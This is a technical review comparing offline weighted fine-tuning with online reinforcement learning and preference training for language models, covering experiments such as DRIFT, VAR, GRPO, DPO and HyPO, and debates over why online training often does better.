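Mu and colleagues compared DRIFT with UFO, an online method for the same kind of task. They trained on competition mathematics and tested on three mathematics benchmarks and three general ones, mostly multiple-choice. A problem counts as solved if any of up to five attempts is right. The next table shows the average over all six benchmarks. The unweighted version trains on DRIFT's samples with every weight set to 1.

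| Model | Untrained | Unweighted | UFO (online) | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.4% | 54.9% | 60.2% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1% | 50.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% |

The averages do not show how the results differed by subject. In mathematics, DRIFT scored higher than UFO on both Qwen2.5-3B (49.5% against 48.5%) and Llama (41.2% against 39.9%). On the general benchmarks, it scored slightly lower on Qwen2.5-3B (71.5% against 71.8%) and clearly lower on Llama (70.1% against 72.3%).

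The general scores are harder to interpret because guessing helps so much. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives four options for each, so a model that never repeats an option always finds the right one within five attempts. Mu and colleagues show a chemistry question on which the UFO model answered B, A, B, D and C, with nearly identical reasoning each time. They suggest that UFO's advantage on multiple-choice questions comes partly from discouraging repetition. The mathematics results are therefore the better test of whether offline training can replace online training here.

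DRIFT's timing comparison is more complete than DGO's because it includes generation time for both DRIFT and UFO. Mu and colleagues timed 200 updates of 128 examples each, on four A800 GPUs and again on four H20s, and report the results only as plots. As the number of turns grows, UFO's time rises steeply because it has to generate whole conversations throughout training, while DRIFT's rises only a little and stays close to that of the unweighted version.

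### A learned reward and answers from a dataset

VAR has also come close to online training, but under different conditions. Du and colleagues used it to train models on about 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset, so they didn't need to generate any answers for training. The same learned reward model supplied the training rewards and scored the trained models' replies to test conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

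On Qwen2.5-3B, VAR averaged 67.25 and GRPO 68.23. On Llama-3.2-3B, VAR averaged 61.51 and GRPO 60.34, although GRPO needed a round of SFT first to train stably. An epoch on Qwen took 42 minutes with VAR and 2 hours 54 minutes with GRPO. On Llama, it took 37 minutes with VAR and 3 hours 8 minutes with GRPO. VAR was therefore 4.1 times as fast per epoch on Qwen and 5.1 times as fast on Llama, so the abstract's claim of "over 5×" holds only for Llama. Time per epoch doesn't measure how long each method takes to reach a given score.

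These scores measure how well each method raised a particular learned reward, not which replies people would prefer. The figures for the untrained Llama model in this comparison are identical to those Du and colleagues give elsewhere for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so at least one row of the table is probably a copying error.

VAR's formula for the weights raises a further doubt, because the reward nearly cancels out of it. The formula estimates Z for a prompt from all the answers in a batch, multiplying each answer's exp(r/β) by its probability under the reference policy. Most of those answers belong to other prompts and are extremely unlikely as replies to this one, so the prompt's own answer dominates the estimate and its weight comes to about B/πref(y|x) for a batch of B answers. If the code follows the published formula, VAR's results are weak evidence about exponential weights.

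### Where online training stayed ahead

Chaudhry's experiment is the clearest negative result. Each problem in its procedural counting task applies a series of filters and operations to a range of integers and has a single integer answer. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on three sets of prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed prompts for which the model's eight answers included both right and wrong ones. The offline method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using 192 answers per prompt sampled from the model before this training. Chaudhry tuned it with 27 runs, nine for each set, but used a single published recipe for GRPO and did not tune it.

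| Training prompts | Offline | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Each score is an average over three training runs on 300 test problems. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so offline training barely changed accuracy when the model always chose its most likely token. The two methods had equal numbers of samples on the easy and mixed prompts, but on the last set GRPO had 19,200 and the offline method had 14,016. GRPO's answers were longer and hit the length limit more often, and answers cut off at the limit counted as failures. Even if every cut-off offline answer were right and every cut-off GRPO answer were wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

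When the models sampled at temperature 1, the offline method raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. A control run that rewarded any answer in the right format, correct or not, reached 60.3%. Gains in sampled accuracy can therefore come largely from formatting, which may also explain some of the gains in other comparisons.

A lack of correct samples explains little of the gap between the offline models and the GRPO models. On the mixed set, the untrained model produced at least one right answer for 95 of the 100 prompts. On a subset of 100 test problems, it solved 98 within 64 attempts, and no GRPO model solved more. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally. On the hardest third of the test set, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the offline models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%.

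The balance between prompts is a more likely cause. Chaudhry kept every distinct correct answer, so the easy prompts dominated the training data. Of the 7,961 answers stored for the mixed set, only 595 (7.5%) came from the 34 hard prompts. DGO's weights would have given those prompts about a third of the total. Chaudhry suggests capping the number of answers per prompt but did not test it. The experiment is therefore evidence against plain rejection sampling, and only indirectly against weighted SFT with a separate Z for each prompt.

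GRPO also learned from wrong answers, used a higher learning rate than some of the offline runs, and drew fresh samples 300 times. Three rounds of fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap on the last set.

The code-verifier experiments of Venkatkrishna and colleagues help to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of learning from wrong answers. They compared GRPO with offline DPO, which learns from wrong answers but has no fresh samples, and with RAFT, which samples throughout training but learns only from right answers. All methods made the same number of updates. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO trailed GRPO by 23.3 points and RAFT trailed it by about 12. At 14 billion parameters, DPO trailed GRPO by only 6.7 points, while RAFT trailed it by about 12.6. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems to have mattered more than fresh samples for the larger model, although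 the three losses also differ in other ways.

The small DPO model failed partly because it gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. At 14 billion parameters, DPO slightly outscored GRPO (67.6% against 66.8%) on the hardest lists, where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. Someone training a model on a limited budget might well accept an average loss of 6.7 points for a fifth of the cost.

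RAFT did much better in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025). It matched or beat PPO and iterative DPO, and an improved version came close to the best results. That paper attributes GRPO's main benefit to dropping prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. RAFT drew new samples during training, so its success shows that learning only from right answers can work, but not that one stored batch is enough. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DPO trained once on stored mathematics answers did much worse than every version that generated new answers during training.

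Stored answers also work poorly when they replace newly generated ones in an unmodified online algorithm. *SuperRL* (2025) fed existing solutions to GRPO as if the model had just generated them, both directly and after the model had rewritten them. Neither version helped, and performance often fell.

### A larger model with long answers

Lu and colleagues trained a much larger model on a single stored batch. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then sampled eight answers to each of 6,068 difficult problems. They removed problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, as well as correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens. This left 30,215 answers, about half of them correct, on which they trained for 800 updates.

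Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on the 2024 problems and from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 problems. Lu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts per problem, but the gains amount to only about 1.6 and 0.4 more problems solved. The average answer to the 2025 problems grew from about 26,000 tokens to 40,000. Most of the improvement came on problems that needed very long answers.

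Lu and colleagues use the loss −R p, where R is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Since p lies between 0 and 1, making a wrong answer less likely can lower its loss only to 0, whereas with a fixed negative weight on log πθ the loss can fall without limit. But the loss doesn't target π*, and the answers came from a sampler that cut off unlikely tokens. They did not run an online version on the same problems, so they showed that one batch can improve a strong 32-billion-parameter model with very long answers, but not that it matches online training.

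### What the matches have in common

DGO, DRIFT and VAR came close to online training on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. DGO and DRIFT had an exact check for each answer. Their tasks were short, with one answer of at most 2,048 tokens for DGO and up to five answers of at most 512 tokens each for DRIFT. The starting models also succeeded often. Qwen3-8B already solved most of GSM8K and more than half of MATH, and about 74% of DRIFT's stored exchanges ended in a correct answer. Under these conditions, a few samples per prompt usually include something worth learning.

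These conditions are not sufficient. Chaudhry's experiment had an exact check, a 4-billion-parameter model, answers of at most 4,352 tokens and a reasonable starting success rate, yet online training still clearly outperformed offline training. One difference is the size of the online gain. GRPO improved on the untrained model by 2.3 and 5.6 points in the DGO comparison, but by 7 to 11.5 points in Chaudhry's. A smaller gain is easier to match, but this can't be the whole explanation, because DRIFT matched a gain of 13.8 points on Qwen2.5-3B.

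The online baselines may also have been poorly tuned. The DGO comparison used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for every method, while Chaudhry's GRPO recipe, also with LoRA, used ten times that rate. The same rate may not suit both a policy gradient and weighted SFT, so GRPO might have scored higher with a rate chosen for it.

In an additional test on Qwen2.5-3B, Mu and colleagues trained with DRIFT for 100 updates and then with UFO for another 100. This reached an average of 62.5%, 2.3 points more than 200 updates of UFO alone. Starting with unweighted SFT gave no such benefit. Online updates could evidently take this model beyond the baseline score, which suggests that the UFO run had not reached its limit. Stored samples could also be used for a low-compute first stage before online training.

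The GRPO baseline in VAR's Llama experiment looks the weakest. After SFT on that model, GRPO scored 60.34, VAR 68.52 and DPO 69.00. A well-tuned GRPO run would probably not fall nearly nine points behind DPO on the reward it was optimising directly. VAR's win on Llama is therefore weak evidence, and the near-tie on Qwen is more informative.

Comparing methods after equal numbers of updates also gives online training an advantage, because it ignores how long each update takes. In 6.79 hours, the GRPO run on GSM8K would have completed only about 15% of its updates. For a developer with a small, fixed budget, offline training may be the better choice even where a longer online run would eventually perform better. None of these experiments tuned both methods thoroughly and then compared them at equal GPU-hours, including the first generation pass.

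## Fixed preference data against fresh comparisons

When a program checks the answers, each fresh sample provides new information about which answers are right. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers before training starts and never see the fresh samples. The online method fits a reward model to their choices and uses it to score the policy's fresh samples. An offline method such as DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Both methods learn from the same human judgements, yet online training usually does better, and researchers disagree about why.

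### Why fresh answers should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe the puzzle using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information they contain about their source. Training a reward model on the comparisons and scoring fresh answers with it are both processing steps, so the scores can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons did.

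Under idealised assumptions, DPO and online KL-regularised reinforcement learning arrive at the same policy. Both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 73% of the time. The reward model then assigns A a reward 1 higher than B's, because σ(1) is about 0.73. At β = 0.5, the best policy for this reward multiplies the reference odds of A over B by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The DPO loss is lowest when β times the difference between the two log-ratios is also 1, which gives the same odds.

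The general proof has two steps. First, DPO treats β log(πθ/πref) as a reward, so training with DPO and fitting a reward model are the same classification problem. They have the same best fit if the policy and reward networks can express exactly the same reward functions. Second, the online stage minimises reverse KL to the target policy for that reward, and this target is the DPO policy. The two methods therefore produce the same policy for any number of comparisons and any coverage, provided that optimisation is perfect at both stages and the network can represent the DPO optimum.

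Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SPIN, a method that pairs each human-written answer with a fresh sample from the model and treats the sample as the loser. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update equals that of SFT. The fresh samples have no average effect because the expected gradient of a model's log-probability over its own samples is zero.

### Answers that nobody compared

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes a difference between the methods to answers missing from the comparisons. If a prompt has three possible answers and the reference policy only ever gives the first two, all the comparisons are between those two, and the DPO loss has no term for the third.

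Let β = 0.1, and suppose the reward implied by the DPO policy is too low by just 0.01 on both known answers. The policy gives each of them exp(−0.01/0.1), or about 90.5%, of its target probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. The reference policy never gives that answer, so the KL penalty in the true objective is infinite. This error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the two known answers.

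In an online method, the third answer appears in the samples as soon as the policy starts to generate it, and the KL term penalises it. This protection depends on the learned reward being bounded, since an infinite score for the third answer would outweigh any penalty. Song and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implied reward, by contrast, has no natural bound. This difference also explains why their result doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which assumes that both methods can express the same rewards.

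Their general result compares two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires π(y)/πref(y) to stay below a constant C for every answer y and every policy π. This includes a policy that always gives the reference's rarest answer, so C must be at least one divided by the reference's probability of that answer. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the average squared reward error under the reference policy is ε, DPO and the online method both lose at most on the order of C√ε, where C is the global constant for DPO and the local constant for the online method.

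The local condition is enough because the online policy can't move arbitrarily far from the reference policy. It scores at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, so if learned rewards lie between −R and R, the penalty β KL is at most 2R. But this bound is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL of 20, and the optimal policy could make some answers up to 485 million times as likely as they are under the reference policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL can still permit very large probability ratios.

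The danger is also smaller for language models than the infinite penalty suggests, because they give every text some probability. If the third answer had a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, the penalty for producing it 9.5% of the time would be about 0.42, which is still a large loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The probability of unseen answers also depends on how the network generalises. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features and compared only the first 50. DPO and online training both raised the probability of the best answer, even though it was unseen. When they used 500 answers with no shared features, DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen half, without evidence that those answers were good.

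HyPO was used to test how much the KL term matters in practice. It keeps the DPO loss on stored comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples, which no reward model scores. The table gives results for Pythia models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
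| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fresh answers can evidently help without new labels. The results are averages of three runs, and the gain at 1.4 billion parameters is less than twice the spread between runs. HyPO's win rates remained below PPO's on the same task. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not explain the whole advantage, and suggest a separate reward model might generalise better.

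### Tests by elimination

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had already looked for the cause by ruling out candidates. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons, treated its preferences as ground truth, and used it to relabel four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena.

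The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter T5 policy directly on the judge's labels. The online method first trained a preference model of the same size on those labels, then used it to label new pairs from the current policy at every step. Both used the IPO loss, which is related to the DPO loss and pushes the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios towards a fixed value.

Longer training moves a policy further from its starting point, and past a certain distance the true win rate falls because the policy exploits errors in its training signal. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. At a given KL, online training generally won more often. Its best result was higher on all four datasets, although the difference was small on harmlessness and Chat Arena. The offline method had the advantage of labels that came straight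 from the judge, and of a wider search, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for it but only one for online training.

The wider range of answers seen in online training can't fully explain why offline training does worse. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run, but training on them in random order did little better than training on the original offline dataset.

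On Chat Arena, however, training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training. On the other datasets, a little shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped only when the order became much more random. The answers apparently need to be only roughly on-policy. With full shuffling, the policy is trained from the start on some pairs from the end of the run, which it would almost never generate at that stage. Learning to rank two such answers may have little effect on the answers it does generate.

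To test whether poor data explained the weaker offline results, Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the judge label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly. In theory, the IPO optimum should have beaten the policy that generated the pairs, but this prediction relies on that policy giving every possible answer a reasonable probability. In practice, its samples cover only a small part of the possible answers.

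In further tests, pairs with one answer from the SFT model and one from an early online policy worked much better than pairs with one answer from an early online policy and one from a late one. The answers within each pair differed clearly in quality in both cases, so that contrast didn't explain the better results, and closeness to the starting model seems to matter more.

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a classifier, predicting that people will prefer the answer with the higher log-ratio. Separate preference models were right on 70% to 90% of their training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. Online policies stayed just below 50% on the same fixed pairs but wrote better answers than offline policies. Among offline policies, Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and win rate.

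Part of the reason is that a policy can rank a pair correctly without making the better answer more likely. All the methods lowered the probability of the dataset's preferred answers, and offline training lowered it most. Offline training still ranked the pairs correctly because it lowered the probability of the rejected answers even more. This leaves open which other answers became more likely.

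Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer of each pair. Online training still beat offline training on most tasks, but on Chat Arena the offline version was as good or slightly better. With SFT, training on the shuffled pairs matched online training. This result, the most relevant to weighted SFT, suggests that for supervised losses the range of answers matters a great deal and their order much less. But the shuffled set contained answers from policies that did not exist before training, so nobody could have collected it in advance.

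**Model size.** Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the 770-million-parameter one. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly with size. The gap with shuffled replay shrank faster, and on two of three tasks a policy about 16 times larger closed much of it. The range of answers may therefore explain more of online training's advantage in large models than it did at 770 million parameters.

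Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamental. Their models were small and old by current standards. They also measured win rates on prompts from the training set, so the results don't show how either method performs on new prompts.

### Is the reward model the real advantage?

Swamy and colleagues argue that fresh samples are not valuable in themselves. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 human comparisons of TL;DR summaries. They used DPO with the same settings for both methods to remove differences in the optimiser. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons, with one added layer to produce a score.

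The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts. Online DPO won clearly more often than offline DPO for the same number of updates, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the number of comparisons varied. A second epoch of offline DPO didn't close the gap, but a round of online DPO starting from the offline DPO policy improved that policy further.

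The second round penalised distance from the offline DPO policy instead of the SFT model, so the final policy could move further from the SFT model. Swamy and colleagues also computed the regularised likelihood objective, including its KL term, and online training still did better. The gain is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

They then considered five existing explanations:

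| Possible reason for the online advantage | Evidence considered |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels add no information, and one could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling |
| Offline methods stay less close to the reference | Adding a KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap, and both methods here used the same regulariser |
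| Fresh samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts with fresh samples barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | A second, online round still helped when all the comparisons came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to new answers | The experiments agree, but this leaves the cause of the better generalisation unexplained |

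Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The information argument concerns what an ideal learner could extract from the comparisons. A real network extracts only part of that, and fresh samples might help it extract more. The test with extra prompts shows that the original number of fresh samples was enough, but not that the run would have worked without them.

To test the last explanation, Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model built from the same network. The first gives one score to a complete answer. The second has to compute its score as a sum of token log-probabilities, as a policy does. The third is the reward implied by DPO, which also includes the reference policy. The first kind was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and the third was the least. They ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many sampled summaries.

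One proposed explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a good answer is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to score the whole summary, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to how well the summary is likely to turn out. In principle, any reward can be converted into a policy and back, but getting a policy from a reward requires a difficult search, while getting a reward from a policy requires only a logarithm. DPO learns the policy directly, so it faces the harder learning problem.

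On this account, the reward model finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and online training then finds a good policy for that rule. Online training therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches every policy the network can represent, including many that fit the comparisons through complicated rules. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would give the same result as online training if it were restricted to the same policies, but nobody has a practical way to impose that restriction directly.

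The argument depends on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Much evidence supports this tendency, but there is no agreed theory of it. For summarisation, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among sampled summaries about as well as one of equal size. A much larger one did no better, so judging these summaries apparently doesn't take a large network.

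Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also identifies the explicit preference model as a key factor. Zhang's controlled experiments compared offline DPO with versions that renew their comparisons. The resulting method, DP3O, fits a preference model and then trains the policy offline on the predicted probabilities. If 70% of people prefer A, a single human label has a 30% chance of favouring B, while a good preference model gives 0.7 every time. Zhang proves that this lower noise gives a tighter generalisation bound than DPO with ordinary labels.

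The preference model adds no new information from humans here either. It combines evidence from many similar comparisons, which DPO has to do within the policy itself. If DP3O's advantage persists at larger scales, developers could get some of the benefit of online training without generating samples during training.

### Cases in which the gap closes

If online training has an advantage because judging is easier than writing, that advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is no easier. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways. They first reduced the summaries to two words, so that writing one took almost no planning. GPT-4o supplied the example summaries and the preferences. A round of online DPO then improved the offline DPO policy by about one percentage point at most.

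The second test used normal summaries but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A reward model needs that summary to score an answer this way, and a policy that had the summary could just copy it out. Online DPO did no better than offline DPO, but a second epoch of offline training brought a small improvement, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

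Song and colleagues' theory could also explain the smaller gap in the two-word test. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better.

In both the ROUGE-L test and the earlier control, in which all the comparisons came from the SFT model, the offline data consisted of the model's own summaries. A second round with a reward model helped when GPT-4o had supplied the labels, but not when ROUGE-L had. Since the summaries came from the same source, the difference probably lies in how easily a network can learn the reward. However, the number of samples behind each pair also differed, with two for the GPT-4o labels and 25 for ROUGE-L.

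In the same control, offline DPO on pairs sampled from the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o roughly matched online DPO starting from the SFT model. This result fits the generation-verification account less well. Swamy and colleagues find it unsurprising, because the online version merely relabels similar samples with a reward model. But if the reward model were the main source of the advantage, it should have helped here too. Much of the original 10-to-12-point gap may be due to the human dataset, whose summaries came from various other policies.

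Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found another condition that closes the gap. In their tasks, the true reward depended only on answer length, but the policy had to learn it through a reward model. In one task, shorter answers were better, but the reference policy rarely produced them. In the other, the best answers were close to the average length, which the reference policy routinely produced.

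They varied how many answers the trainer collected before each set of updates, so that larger collections meant staler data. When short answers were best, fresher data led to faster learning and shorter answers. When answers of average length were best, freshness made almost no difference. Fresh data again helped more when 95% of the preference data consisted of artificially shortened answers, quite unlike the reference policy's own. Fresher samples also gave higher rewards on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic set of instructions.

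Tajwar and colleagues also compared fully offline losses, including exponentially weighted SFT. DPO did much better than weighted SFT when the best answers were rare under the reference policy, and about as well when they were common. They attribute this to DPO's negative gradient, which pushes down the probability of the losing answers. Fresh sampling and the negative gradient each helped on its own, and DPO on fresh samples did best on the tasks where the best answers were rare.

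Reusing each fresh answer a few times was often harmless. PPO learned about as well with eight updates per answer as with one, partly because of its clipping. Best-of-N training, which has no clipping, improved when Tajwar and colleagues increased the updates per answer from one to two, but heavy reuse made it worse. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm.

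### Models for which fixed data work better

Fresh comparisons aren't always better than fixed ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice ...?*, found that on-policy comparisons were three times as effective as static ones for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. They tested five model families and two losses, DPO and SLiC-HF.

They explain this with two stages of training. During preference injection, the model still has to learn what people like, and it benefits from diverse answers. During preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality answers. They also propose a way to measure which stage a model has reached. It makes sense that a model early in training would learn little from its own answers if they all share the same faults. Answers from other models can show it alternatives it would rarely produce.

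Tang and colleagues found that answers close to the starting model worked best, which seems to conflict with this result. But they had first fine-tuned their policies on both answers of every pair in all four datasets, so the fixed data were already fairly close to what the policies would write. Neither result shows which source is better in general, because "static data" can range from a model's own earlier samples to the answers of a much stronger system.

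The reward model can also be the weak point. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to label preferences for one with 3 billion, warns that using such a labeller in online DPO may give poor results unless it keeps learning as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues likewise found that their preference model became less accurate on answers from later policies. A simple preference model may be easy to learn from the original comparisons but still fail on answers unlike the ones they contain.

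The generation-verification gap isn't universal. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that found no gap for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts found one, but only for certain amounts of exposure to the facts during training. Judging whether a stated fact is true may require much the same memory as stating it. If Swamy and colleagues are right, online preference training should help less with facts than with style or planning, but Swamy and colleagues didn't test this.

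Recent comparisons suggest that fresh sampling still helps with larger models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow open-ended instructions. Averaged over two judges, online DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 56.6% higher than offline DPO's in relative terms, and its ArenaHard score was 45.6% higher. Online DPO also slightly outscored online GRPO, so the advantage of fresh sampling doesn't depend on using a policy-gradient method.

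Results from mathematics are only roughly comparable, because the rewards come from correct answers rather than learned preferences. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), online training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K scored slightly below the best offline methods and cost 46 times as much. At 1.5 billion parameters, online training reached 58.0%, against 54.4% for SFT. The paper suggests that the larger model found enough correct solutions to keep improving its own training data. The online advantage appeared here only with the larger model, whereas Tang and colleagues saw it shrink slowly as model size increased.

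### Where the two main studies disagree

Tang and colleagues consider on-policy sampling essential, while Swamy and colleagues consider it only a practical way to find the best policy for a reward model that was easier to learn. They disagree less than this suggests because they define "online" differently. Tang and colleagues draw new samples at every step, whereas Swamy and colleagues sample once, from the policy at the start of the run, and then train on that batch. Swamy and colleagues' online DPO is therefore offline training on precomputed answers by the definition used earlier.

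The table arranges the main experiments by where the answers came from and who labelled them. DP3O is Zhang's method.

| Source of the answers | Labels from people or the final judge | Labels from a learned reward or preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | Ordinary offline training | DP3O |
| One batch from the SFT model | Swamy: about level with reward-model labels | Swamy: 10 to 12 points above ordinary offline training |
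| All stages of an online run, shuffled | No result | Tang: little better than offline with IPO, level with online for a supervised loss |
| Current policy at every step | Tang: the fixed opponent in the evaluation | Tang: better than offline training |

In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, replacing the human dataset with the model's own answers produced the biggest improvement, and this didn't require continuous sampling. The reward model was useful because it could label those answers without more human work, but GPT-4o's labels worked about as well.

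The gap Tang and colleagues found must have a different main cause, since their fixed dataset already resembled the SFT model's answers and had the judge's own labels. Their online training gained from continuing to sample as the policy changed. Shuffled replay also shows that labels from a preference model aren't enough. The shuffled pairs had the same labels as in the online run, but with IPO they lost most of their benefit when used out of order.

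Swamy and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models chose better summaries, while Tang and colleagues found that more accurate policies didn't write better answers. Both findings can be true because a reward model only has to rank the answers it receives, whereas a policy can rank a stored pair correctly and still be likely to write something worse.

Three explanations for the gap remain plausible, and all three could be true. Offline losses don't control what happens to answers outside the dataset, and HyPO closes part of the gap by adding that control. A policy learns more from comparisons between answers it might currently write, at least once it has learned the basics. A separate reward model can also be easier to learn than a policy, which would explain why the reward model is more accurate and why online DPO failed under ROUGE-L. The experiments give less support to the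 ideas that offline data are simply low quality or that larger policies will remove the problem.

Weighted SFT on the reference policy's own samples already avoids the mismatch in Swamy and colleagues' human dataset, and it can use a reward model's score for every sample. But it lacks the answers that later policies would have written, and with a supervised loss, those answers seem to account for most of what online training adds.

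## Renewing the samples during training

To get answers from later versions of the model, a trainer can pause training occasionally while the current model generates a new batch, rather than generating answers before every update.

Old samples may lack the answers that a better policy would give, which limits training with any loss. They can also destabilise policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, whose ratio πθ/πold tends to drift away from 1 during training. Weighted SFT avoids this drift because its weights stay fixed while the model trains. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this as the reason its method, for models that refine a whole text in steps, stayed stable through 24 updates on each batch.

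### Several mild rounds equal one sharp round

As with reward-weighted regression, n exact rounds with a penalty of β, each starting from the previous round's policy, produce the target policy for a penalty of β/n, because their weights multiply to exp(nr/β). If the rounds use different values of β, the values of 1/β add.

For the earlier prompt that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, a round at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a right answer by e², or about 7.4.

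| Round | Success rate before | Success rate after | Weight of a right answer | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% | 6.9 | 299 |
| 2 | 7% | 36% | 5.1 | 42 |
| 3 | 36% | 80% | 2.3 | 7 |
| 4 | 80% | 97% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 97% | 99.6% | 1.03 | 1 |

Five rounds reach the same target as a single round at β = 0.1, but no answer has a weight above 7 in any of them, while the single round needs a weight of 99.6. Smaller weights are easier to estimate. Estimating Z to within 10% took about 9,800 samples in a single round, while five rounds reach the same combined precision with about 1,350 in total, if every round fits its target exactly.

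### The first success still has to come from somewhere

Later rounds sample successes easily because the policy has already moved towards them, but the first round samples from the 1% policy, as a purely offline run would. If none of those first samples succeeds, there is nothing to reweight.

When the model has found no right answer to a prompt, its successes on other prompts can help. Suppose there are many prompts of this difficulty, and the model samples eight answers to each per round at β = 0.1. In the first round, it solves about 8% of the prompts. If the prompts have nothing in common, the model improves only on the ones it solved, and after three rounds (24 answers per prompt) it has solved only 21% of them.

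Now suppose that all the prompts depend on one skill, so that training raises the success rate on every prompt to the share of weight that right answers received, about 8%. The second round then produces at least one right answer on 47% of the prompts. If training raises the success rate on every prompt to that level, the third round produces at least one on 99%. A single batch of 24 answers per prompt would have done so on only 21%, because all 24 would come from the original policy, which succeeds 1% of the time. Real training lies between these extremes, so the value of renewing the samples depends heavily on how much the prompts rely on the same skills.

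### The original KL anchor

If each round penalises only distance from the previous round's policy, nothing limits how far the policy can move from the original model over many rounds. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) criticise REBEL, an iterative regression method, for this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. If each regression fit is exact, REBEL's policy eventually gives only the highest-reward answers.

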